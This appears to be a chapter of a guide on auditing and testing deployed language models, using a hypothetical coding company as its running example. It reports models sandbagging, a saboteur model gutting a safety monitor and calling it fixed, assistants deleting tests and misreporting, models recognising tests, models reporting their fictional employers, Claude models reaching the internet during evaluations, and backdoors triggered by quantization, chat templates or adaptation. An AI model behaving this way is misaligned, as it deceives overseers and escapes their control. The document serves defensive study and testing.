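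The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.03, and chance alone should produce three or four results that extreme among 120 comparisons with the baseline. Reliably detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% takes about 410 answers per prompt version, by the formula used earlier for comparing versions. The finding is more credible because the words with significant effects are politically related. Pooling every combination that mentions Tibet would test the finding better than any single combination.

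CrowdStrike also found that DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. The model shows its reasoning before it answers, and in some of these cases it planned the code in detail before refusing. No external filter was running, so the refusals came from the model's weights.

None of this shows that anyone planted a backdoor, and CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things in general, and that this affected its code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow matter makes a model's behaviour worse in unrelated areas. The refusals look like an undisclosed policy, while the worse code looks accidental. A paired-prompt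 test can show that a word changes the result, but several causes could produce the same change.

A good way to narrow them down would be to compare words that are politically sensitive in China with words that are unpleasant everywhere. CrowdStrike's list included the Islamic State, but the post gives no separate figure for it. The post also doesn't report how much the same words affected code from the two Western models used for comparison. CrowdStrike found that a smaller model, made by training Meta's Llama on DeepSeek-R1's answers, often showed even stronger biases. A deployer who picked that model because it was built on Llama could have inherited the problem without using DeepSeek's weights.

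CrowdStrike sells security products, and its post lists the added phrases but not the full set of tasks. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) brought the study to a wider audience but did not replicate it. Until another team repeats the test, the exact percentages are one vendor's measurement. A deployer can run its own version of the test with the names of customers and countries it serves, and should remove those names from the code before grading so that the grader cannot react to them.

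### The US government's tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, has also tested Chinese open-weight models, but with fixed questions. Its first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The government's AI Action Plan had called for evaluations of foreign AI systems, so the work had both a political and a technical purpose.

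NIST (2025) reports that when CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. These results matter to a deployer whose users might misuse the system, but they don't show whether a model writes worse code for some customers than for others.

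Later evaluations put more weight on capability. In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 and found it about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

In the V4 evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private set built by CAISI, they scored 44% and 78%. The private tasks may be harder, since Anthropic's Opus 4.6 also fell, from 79% to 60%. Even so, a company choosing a coding model from the public scores alone would have thought V4 Pro much closer to GPT-5.5 than it was on unfamiliar work.

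### One automated audit from start to finish

In an automated audit, a language model explores how another model behaves. Anthropic's open-source tool *Petri* (2025) uses three models. The auditor invents a situation and converses with the target, the model under test. The judge then grades the transcript. Anthropic has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI developer.

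An audit begins with a seed instruction, a short brief in ordinary language. The coding company could tell the auditor to ask for an urgent repair to a login module, make the proper repair slow and a shortcut easy, and see what the assistant reports afterwards. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing such situations and that vague briefs led to unrealistic tests. So people still choose which situations to test, even though they don't specify what the target will do in them. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 seeds, each of which can run for up to 30 turns, and a full run typically takes a few hours.

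The auditor writes the target's instructions, plays the user and makes up the output of any tools the target calls. If the target refuses, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try another approach. Early auditors often gave up after one refusal or kept pushing until the target misbehaved. Others asked leading questions, so the target only did what the questions suggested.

Suppose the assistant deletes a failing test and reports that it has repaired the login module. By default, the judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 36 qualities, including deception of the user and a catch-all for misaligned behaviour. The judge must pick out quotations before writing a summary, and Anthropic found that this made it less likely to invent details.

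Next, someone at the company reads the transcripts with the highest scores, because the scores alone are not enough. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless versions as controls. Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 seeds. The automated reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Bowman, who did not know which models were which, then read selected transcripts and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

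The judge had flagged nearly all the incriminating conversations, but they did not stand out in the averages because even the harmless models behaved erratically in many others. One saboteur, when asked to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported it fixed. A person could recognise the sabotage by reading that conversation alone. The exercise was easier than a real search, though, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide.

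A bad answer found among thousands may also be a fluke, so the coding company has to try to replicate it. It can save the conversation up to just before the assistant deleted the test, then generate the next step 20 more times. Rerunning the whole audit would produce a different conversation, because the auditor adapts to each reply. When the company counts how often the assistant deletes the test, it should leave out the original answer, which it chose for being bad.

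The company then gives the same saved conversation to a control model. If it suspects the compressed copy, the best control is the original weights; otherwise, a similar model from another supplier will do. Suppose the assistant deletes the test in 9 of 20 new attempts and the control does so in 1 of 20. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so the company has evidence that the behaviour is particular to this model. If the control deletes the test in 8 of 20, the company still has a problem, but replacing the model probably won't solve it.

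Finally, the company changes one feature of the scene at a time to find out what causes the behaviour. Anthropic did this after tests with Petri showed that some models tried to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing. It varied how independently the model worked, whether the employer's leaders were involved, how dramatic the documents sounded, and whether there was any wrongdoing at all. Models were more likely to report when they had more independence and when leaders were involved. But some still tried to report a company for putting clean water into the sea, even though the documents called it harmless, so the models were partly responding to the way the story was set up rather than to any harm.

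Once the company has confirmed a fault, it can add the saved conversation to the fixed prompts that it runs on every new version.

### How often auditors find a planted behaviour

A list of findings doesn't show how good a search was, because nobody knows what it missed. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which they plant a behaviour in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. (Contests to find a planted trigger set a narrower task.)

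Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Three of four human teams found the aim. The fourth had only API access, without the weights or the training data.

In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator played the same game and won 13% of the time. It often fixated on its first theory. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internal activity and for searching its training data were key to winning, and a deployer rarely has the training data. In a separate test, an agent that held hundreds of conversations found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review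 the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

A test of one model with one hidden aim gives little evidence about other cases. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, and trained them not to confess. Their investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each target 16 times with each set of tools. The table shows how often it succeeded with some of these sets and what access each method needs.

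| Method added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | A chat API | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | A chat API | 30.9% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with many varied openings | An API that allows this, or the weights | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | Control of the chat format | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many varied openings | Control of the chat format | 58.0% |
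| Steering internal activity towards honesty | The weights | 22.3% |

The three most successful methods are black-box tests, but they require more control over the input than many suppliers allow. The coding company can use all three on the model it downloaded, but it may have only ordinary chat access to its second model.

Their advantage shows with targets that had a behaviour called Contextual Optimism, which meant they gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed the behaviour, because the investigator had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When another model helped the investigator make the target write users' messages, the target invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator followed up on this. It then succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on targets with the weaker training against confession. A paired-prompt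 test that varied the user's employer would also have found the behaviour, but only if the tester had thought to include Anthropic.

Petri did worse than plain chat overall but better on some behaviours. In 41 of 64 runs, it helped the investigator identify models that defer to users who are wrong, compared with 17 runs for plain chat. For models that withhold information to protect animals, the counts were 37 with Petri and 60 with plain chat. Many of Petri's standard seeds involved high-stakes sabotage, and the investigator wasted questions on ideas it took from the resulting transcripts. Deployers using Petri should write seeds about their own work and run some sessions without Petri's summaries.

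Investigators' success also depended on how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, they succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess to it. Nobody knows which group a real model with a hidden fault would resemble.

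Better tools can change these figures quickly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that honesty steering made their investigator perform worse, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of about 83% to 91% with an improved version of steering, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. Those tests used only models trained on documents, and steering requires access to the model's weights.

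The success rates also depend on the scoring. Each AuditBench investigator submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any one was right, even if the other nine were false findings. *Distill to Detect* (2026) set a stricter test for hidden preferences, such as a preference for owls or Fanta. The auditor's final report had to name the preference, and concluding that the model "seems biased" counted as a failure. A deployer needs something close to the stricter standard, since somebody has to investigate every guess.

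Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 AuditBench models with a control, an unmodified Qwen3-14B. Under criteria set in advance, each model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and at a rate clearly more than 20 percentage points above the control's. Only seven models met both criteria.

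### False alarms on harmless models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could avoid accusing harmless models of sandbagging, which means performing below one's ability in a test. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. Any of the five could also have odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

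The team of three or four auditors spent 160 person-hours on the first phase. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal activity, but not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers, largely because they relied on transcripts and prompting, and the harmless models' habits looked suspicious.

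The sandbagging models were hard to catch with black-box tests because the red team had trained them to imitate a real, weaker model. Their wrong answers looked like that model's genuine mistakes. Black-box methods had mostly worked in a trial game with simpler models.

In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the auditors could train the models a little further. Training on one correct worked example was enough to bring out a sandbagger's full ability, which exposed the one they had missed. But training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Ten models across two games, with one team of auditors, are too few to estimate a general error rate, but the results show why a deployer should include a model it believes to be clean without telling the testers which one it is. If the testers flag that model too, their findings against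 the others are less credible.

### Judges with the same blind spots

Language models learn from similar text, and some also learn from one another's answers, so a model acting as a judge may approve of behaviour that its training encouraged. When Anthropic had five models grade the same Petri transcripts, it found some evidence that judges favour models from their own family. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did. The judge o4-mini mostly gave scores of 1 or 10 and consistently rated troubling transcripts too low.

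Developers have responded by combining judges. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each graded every transcript. This reduces the influence of any one family's bias, but all three judges can still make the same mistake if they all learned it. For code, the coding company can avoid part of the problem by running the program and checking it with an ordinary security scanner. For everything else, people have to grade a sample of transcripts. The sample should include transcripts with high scores, to find the judge's false alarms, and transcripts with low scores, to find behaviour it missed.

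### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, and automated auditors' messages contain many clues. Anthropic found that its auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real people did in their chats, and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. Some invented emails were dated before the target's training had ended, so they could not have come from a live conversation.

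For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often the Claude models being tested said they were in a test. Anthropic has no firm evidence about models that recognise a test without saying so. To make the scenarios look natural, the researchers also hid the opportunities for bad behaviour more deeply in ordinary material, and some models missed them. A lower rate of misconduct could therefore result from models missing these opportunities rather than behaving better.

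Tests can also use material from real deployments. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* describes running the audit inside a real coding tool, with its actual instructions, and having the auditor revise its messages. Together, these changes tripled the rate at which audits won realism comparisons, and targets mentioned much less often that they were being tested. In another study, Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code, which raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which targets cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. Recognising the test may have had little effect on cheating, or the targets may still have been able to detect the tests.

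Deployers can make a test more realistic than most researchers can. The coding company has the assistant's real instructions, its tools and a record of what programmers asked it last week. It can copy a project into an isolated environment, replay those requests and change one detail at a time. The main difference from ordinary work is then that the company checks every answer.

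## Testing the exact combination that will run

The coding company's programmers always use the model through an assistant, which combines a compressed copy of the model's weights, an adapter, a chat template, tools, and an engine, the software that loads the weights and generates text. This exact combination, including settings such as the temperature, is the assistant's configuration. A test result for one configuration may not apply to another, even if they differ in only one part.

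### Compressed copies of the same weights

Chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies, which round each weight to one of sixteen values. Third parties often make these copies with a single command, and people usually check only that the copies are still capable. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested whether 4-bit copies of three small models refused the same requests as the originals. Given 400 prompts designed to get past safety training, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless prompts written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harmful requests.

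Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction on a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer. Its share of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. The third model showed no significant change on either test. The number of bits per weight didn't predict these results. A copy of Qwen2.5-3B made with the program llama.cpp behaved like the original, while another copy with the same number of bits per weight behaved differently.

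Two compression methods can change the same model's behaviour in opposite directions. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, trained a larger Qwen model to have a hidden preference for pandas. At full precision, it named the panda as its favourite animal about 55% of the time, compared with 17% for control models. This barely changed at 8 bits. At 4 bits, one common method raised the figure to 64% and another lowered it to about 29%, although the two methods' rounding errors were almost the same size.

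The model had learned this preference from lists of numbers written by another model that also preferred pandas. Compression hardly affected the preference in models that had learned it from text about pandas. A deployer rarely knows how a model acquired a habit, so it can't tell in advance whether compression will affect that habit. The experiment covered only one harmless preference in one model, and its results don't show how much compression would affect code.

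An attacker could exploit the same gap. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) examines behaviour that appears only after compression and concludes that certifying the full-precision model does not guarantee how the compressed one will behave.

The coding company's servers are too small for the original weights, but it can rent a larger machine for a day and run both versions on the same prompts. It should also run an 8-bit copy as a control, because otherwise it could mistake ordinary instability for damage from compression. In Kaya's study, 8-bit copies changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, although the overall rates did not change significantly.

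As with updates, an unchanged average can hide a problem. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) points out that a model and its compressed copy can both score 75% while getting different questions right. The company should therefore also compare results task by task where a mistake would be serious, such as in handling payments.

### Adapters and other changes after download

Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its safeguards without changing its performance on tasks. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes their joint guidance. If the coding company checks only whether its adapter improves the code, it could miss weakened safeguards.

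Adapting a model can also activate a backdoor that was dormant when the model arrived. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies image-recognition models whose backdoor works only if the user has adapted the model by prompt learning and the trigger appears in the image. Prompt learning leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a learned pattern to every input image. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that on one test the trigger fooled the unadapted model 0.10% of the time, the same rate as for a clean model. After adaptation, the trigger worked close to 99% of the time on standard image tests.

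Yang and colleagues tested six published defences and called them largely ineffective. Neural Cleanse and ABS, which look for signs of a backdoor, rated all six poisoned models as clean. A third detector, MNTD, caught the larger models of one type but missed most of the others. The remaining three, NAD, CLP and D-BR, try to remove a backdoor. CLP suppressed it but damaged the model too badly for normal use, and D-BR left the backdoor in place.

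Help Net Security notes that researchers have no record of this attack in deployed systems, and it works only if the user adapts the model in one particular way. The attack still shows why a clean scan at download is not enough. The company should repeat its scans and tests with the adapter loaded, although they may still miss a backdoor.

### Chat templates and engines

The chat template determines what text the model receives. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a non-malicious mismatch between the template in use and the one used in training led models to comply with requests they would otherwise have refused.

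Fogel and colleagues then tested tampered templates on eighteen models without changing any weights. Accuracy on factual questions stayed within about two percentage points of normal on average when the trigger was absent, but fell from an average of 90% to 15% when it was present. The files passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. The team repeated the tests on three of the models with four engines. Results differed by less than 5% on average, so switching engines would not have protected a deployer.

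Without the trigger, a tampered template sends the model the same text as a clean one. The company can find the tampering by comparing the template line by line with the one the model's developer published. The template is easy to overlook because GGUF, a common format for compressed models, stores it in the same file as the weights. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face but only 3,130 distinct templates, so a clean template will usually match one that many other files use.

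The choice of engine can still matter. Some engines use their own template formats, so the same model may receive differently formatted text after a switch. Bugs in the software that runs a model can also make its answers worse without changing the weights, as three bugs at Anthropic did in 2025.

### Connecting tools

Models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly in conversation, and may not apply that training when they can use tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmful requests in plain chat, then matching requests with tools connected that could, for example, transfer money, retrieve patient records or change a student's grade. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were connected. The tools may not explain the whole difference, because the second version of each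 request was also reworded to name the tools to use.

The model with the lowest rate, Command R, looked safe mainly because it seldom used tools. It called one on only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. A company should therefore measure unsafe calls as a share of both all requests and all calls.

The system prompt also affected the rate. With explicit safety reminders instead of a neutral prompt, the rate fell from 25% to 3% for Google's Gemma 3, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. An instruction that works well with one model may be much less effective with its replacement.

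A model can also decline a harmful request in its text while carrying it out with a tool call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found cases of this in all six models it tested, and counted 219 even with system prompts that stressed safety. A judge who read only the text would have marked each of them as a refusal.

### Testing what will be deployed

The company should therefore test the files and settings it will deploy, and retest them whenever one changes. Masud and Shefa state this rule for compression, but it applies equally to adapters, templates, engines, tools and instructions.

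The company needs a record of what it tested. For each file, the record should contain a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. It should also list the versions of the engine and libraries, the system prompt, the tools and their permissions, and settings such as temperature and reasoning. A start-up script can then compare the installed files with the record and refuse to launch the assistant if they differ. A matching hash shows that a file is the one the company tested, and a publisher's signature can also show where it came from. For the second model, behind the API, the company can only record the version name and the date of the test.

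When the configuration changes, the company can test the new one against the previous one. It should also repeat a test of the assistant at work, because comparing written answers will not show what it does with its tools.

### A system test for the coding assistant

For this test, the company copies a real project onto a separate machine, installs the assistant exactly as its programmers will use it, and cuts the machine off from the internet and the company's own systems. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Before the test starts, someone should try to reach an outside address from the machine and confirm that the attempt fails.

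The assistant still needs its second model, so the company has to leave one route open. A gateway can forward requests only to that model's supplier and keep a copy of each. Local stand-ins can replace other services, such as the website that supplies software packages, so the assistant can finish its work.

Next, the company plants fake passwords and cloud keys as bait where its projects normally keep real ones. The fakes should look genuine but not give access to anything. If every run gets different fake keys, the company can trace any key that turns up in a request or a piece of code to the run it came from.

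The test uses a recorder that the assistant cannot alter. It logs every tool call with its arguments, every command, every file the assistant reads or changes, and every attempted connection, including those the network blocks. A blocked attempt counts as a failure because it might have succeeded on a programmer's computer.

The assistant then does ordinary work, such as repairing a failing test, adding a login page or preparing a program for release. Hostile requests belong in the test plan too, but they can't replace ordinary ones, because an attacker who wants a backdoor to work may choose a trigger that comes up naturally in the victim's work.

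The company should write its rules for judging the log before it sees the results. For example, a configuration fails at once if it sends out a fake key or contacts an address that is not on the approved list. Reading a settings file is harder to judge, since a legitimate repair may require it. For such cases, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests building a statistical profile of normal calls and flagging departures from it. If the previous configuration read the settings file in 2 of 50 login tasks and the new one reads it in 30, the company should find out why.

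Programs can check most of these rules automatically, though with some false alarms. Gupta and colleagues wrote 20 such checks, which flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model. At those rates, the company would have to investigate about three to seven false alarms for every 200 ordinary tasks.

In October 2026 the security vendor ProjectDiscovery tested a backdoored Qwen model it had built, running it through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* reports that the model handled all 50 ordinary requests correctly but sent out the project's credentials when the trigger appeared. Testing with fake keys and a connection log is meant to catch this kind of theft. It would have done so in any run that contained the trigger, but the 50 ordinary requests would have left a clean log.

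Sometimes the harm happens after the assistant has finished. Fogel and colleagues gave a coding agent a tampered template, and in five trials without the trigger it built normal web applications. When the trigger appeared, the agent added code that sent login data to an outside server once somebody opened the application, and it did not mention this code in its explanation to the developer. The company should therefore also run the programs that the assistant writes, on the same isolated machine, and log their connections.

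An isolated test can also exaggerate a danger. Anthropic recreated one of its July incidents in a simulation and tested two newer models in it. Both sometimes took harmful actions, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. They might not have taken those actions on a real network. A company that finds a harmful action in the log should read what the model wrote just before it.

### Choosing among 480 configurations

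Suppose the company is still choosing among four file formats, three templates, five adapters, four engines and two sets of tools. That makes 4 × 3 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 480 possible configurations. Detecting a rise in failures from 2% to 5% takes 585 prompts per configuration, so testing all 480 would take 280,800 answers.

Software testers often handle this problem with pairwise testing. They choose a small number of configurations so that every pair of settings occurs at least once: each adapter runs with each format, each format with each engine, and so on. There are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of adapter and format, and each run covers only one, so the company needs at least 20 runs.

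Twenty runs are also enough. Each cell in the plan below is one run, where E is the engine, T is the template and S is the set of tools.

| | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Format 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter 1 | E1, T1, S1 | E2, T2, S1 | E3, T3, S2 | E4, T1, S2 |
| Adapter 2 | E2, T3, S2 | E1, T1, S2 | E4, T1, S1 | E3, T2, S1 |
| Adapter 3 | E3, T1, S1 | E4, T3, S1 | E1, T2, S2 | E2, T1, S2 |
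| Adapter 4 | E4, T2, S2 | E3, T1, S2 | E2, T1, S1 | E1, T3, S1 |
| Adapter 5 | E1, T2, S1 | E2, T3, S2 | E3, T1, S1 | E4, T2, S2 |

At 585 prompts per run, this takes 11,700 answers instead of 280,800. If some combinations can't run, for example because an engine can't load one of the formats, the company has to draw up a new plan without them.

Pairwise testing relies on an assumption from ordinary software, that most faults need only one or two particular settings to appear. Some faults need three. The five kinds of setting give 438 three-way combinations, and each run covers ten, so the plan's 20 runs leave at least 238 untested. The plan covers 20 of the 80 combinations of format, adapter and engine, so if a fault needs one particular combination of these, the plan has a one in four chance of including it. Covering every three-way combination would take at least 80 runs.

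Pairwise testing can help the company rule out bad choices, but it leaves 460 of the 480 complete configurations untested. If the company picks one of those, it needs to run the full set of prompts and the system test on that configuration before any programmer uses it.

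## Measuring how much the tests have covered

The pairwise plan of 20 runs tests about 4% of the 480 complete configurations. That figure measures coverage, the share of something relevant that a set of tests has examined. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the aim of red-teaming as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". Nobody can calculate what percentage of a harm surface has been tested, so the coding company has to measure coverage of things it can count, four of which are useful.

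| Dimension | What the company wants to know | A figure it can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | How much of what programmers send resembles something it has tested | Share of last month's requests with a close match among the test prompts |
| Behaviours | How much of what the assistant does it has already seen and judged | Estimated share of future transcripts that will show a known kind of behaviour |
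| Configurations | Which combinations of parts it has run | Share of the configurations in use that it has tested |
| Time | How much of the year its results apply to | Share of days, and of updates to any part, followed by a test |

The number of prompts doesn't show how much the tests have covered, because ten thousand prompts could all ask for the same login page, on one configuration, on one afternoon. The number of faults found can mislead too. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which an automated search found 44 vulnerabilities, but in only two of six threat categories. When the researchers required the search to spread out, it reached all six.

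A completed risk checklist shows that each listed risk has at least one test. It doesn't show how many kinds of request the testers tried, on which configuration or how long ago, and it leaves out any risk that nobody listed. The categories are also broad. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) compares three published catalogues of language-model errors, the largest of which sorts about 300,000 failures into 15 to 20 categories. One tick on such a list could stand for thousands of different faults. The paper suggests plotting the number of kinds of failure found against the number of failures examined. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the testers have probably missed many kinds.

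### Do more varied prompts find more faults?

Nobody can list every possible input, so researchers often measure how much the test prompts differ from one another. They may compare the wording, count the topics or attack techniques, or measure the distances between the prompts' embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together.

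More varied tests tend to succeed less often. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) found that some ways of generating prompts gave varied tests and others gave difficult ones. In *RedTopic* (2025), methods that started from a list of topics covered more subjects but succeeded less often, while most of the others succeeded often but repeated the same subjects. RedTopic's method, designed to achieve both variety and success, found 50% more distinct topic-level vulnerabilities within 100 interactions.

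*STELLAR* (2026) compared test methods by the share of clusters of similar failures each reached. On GPT-5-Chat, which rarely failed, its guided search reached up to 98% of the clusters, more than any other method. On weaker models, random prompts and a plan that combined prompt features systematically sometimes did equally well. The clusters contain only failures that have been found, so 98% isn't the share of all the failures that exist.

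Sampling deliberately different answers to the same prompt can also help testers find failures. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) found more unsafe answers this way than with plain repeated sampling in nearly all settings. Results against another sampling method were mixed for Qwen models.

A model can also have a high count of different failures simply because it fails often. Across the models in *ProbeLLM* (2026), the number of failure clusters was strongly correlated with the error rate (0.864). The paper presents this as a sign that cluster counts measure the diversity of failures, but more failures would fill more clusters anyway. Comparing the same number of failures from each model would be fairer.

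Varied prompts tend to find more kinds of fault, though not always more faults. Diversity scores are hard to compare across studies because, as *AutoPI* (2026) points out, each study measures diversity over its own set of strategies. A tool can also have many strategies but use few of them. *AutoPI* describes one with seven strategies, two of which supply about 80% of its examples. The company should therefore record how often its testers used each technique as well as how often it worked.

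### What a run without failures shows

Suppose the assistant fails on a share p of requests, and the company tests n independent requests. The chance that all of them pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To get an upper bound on p with 95% confidence, the company looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

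p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n test prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 prompts without a failure, the bound is 0.03%. A service with a million requests a day could get that result and still fail 300 times a day. For a company whose programmers send 5,000 requests a day, the bound is one or two failures a day.

Small test sets give much weaker bounds. AdvBench, a widely used test set, contains 520 harmful requests. Kaur (2026) calculated in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model that fails once in 1,000 requests would pass all 520 about 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 requests.

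The bound holds only if the company draws its test prompts from the same distribution as real requests. If all 10,000 prompts concern Python and a third of the real work is in Java, the clean run gives no bound for Java. Published test sets are a poor substitute for real requests. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. The company's best source is a random sample of its own logs, or of requests to the previous assistant if the new one isn't in use yet.

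Independence matters too. Suppose the 10,000 prompts come from 400 templates with 25 variations each. With a correlation of 0.1 between variations on the same template, the usual correction divides the sample size by

1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4

The run then counts as about 2,900 independent prompts, and the bound rises from 0.03% to about 0.1%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model when clustering is strong. In adaptive testing, where an expert bases each probe on the last answer, Kaur counts even a campaign of 100 probes as one trial.

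The checker that grades the answers also has to recognise failures. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles. The company can measure this by running the test on a model known to have the fault and on a clean control model, as in an open-ended search. Kaur uses made-up rates to show why the company needs both models. If a campaign flags 90% of bad models and 10% of good ones, a clean result cuts the odds that the model is bad by a factor of nine. If it flags 85% of the good ones instead, the factor is only 1.5.

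A model can answer a prompt safely once and harmfully the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next token. When the team sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Deployers can't sample every prompt that many times. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to choose which prompts to sample more, using the first few results and what the prompts have in common.

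Suppliers often leave out the numbers deployers need for these calculations. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule may not mean zero failures.

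### Estimating the behaviour nobody has seen

The rule of three requires a definition of failure, which an open-ended search doesn't have. The company can still sort its transcripts by what the assistant did, such as editing a settings file, skipping a test or asking for permission. Suppose it sorts 5,000 transcripts into 300 kinds of behaviour, and 40 kinds appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next transcript shows a new kind is

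40 / 5,000 = 0.8%

We can see why by comparing each transcript with the other 4,999. For 40 of the 5,000, or 0.8%, no other transcript shows the same kind of behaviour. The next transcript would be compared with 5,000 instead of 4,999, so its chance of showing a new kind is also about 0.8%. At 5,000 requests a day, about 40 a day would show behaviour that nobody has reviewed, though most of it may be harmless.

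Ecologists use this method to estimate how many animals in a forest belong to species they haven't yet caught. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied it to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to make software fail. Over a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing six open-source programs, the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs. This was true even though the fuzzer chose new inputs based on earlier results, which breaks the assumption of random sampling. That is mildly encouraging for automated audits of language models, where the auditor also follows up on what it finds, but crashes are much easier to classify than conversations.

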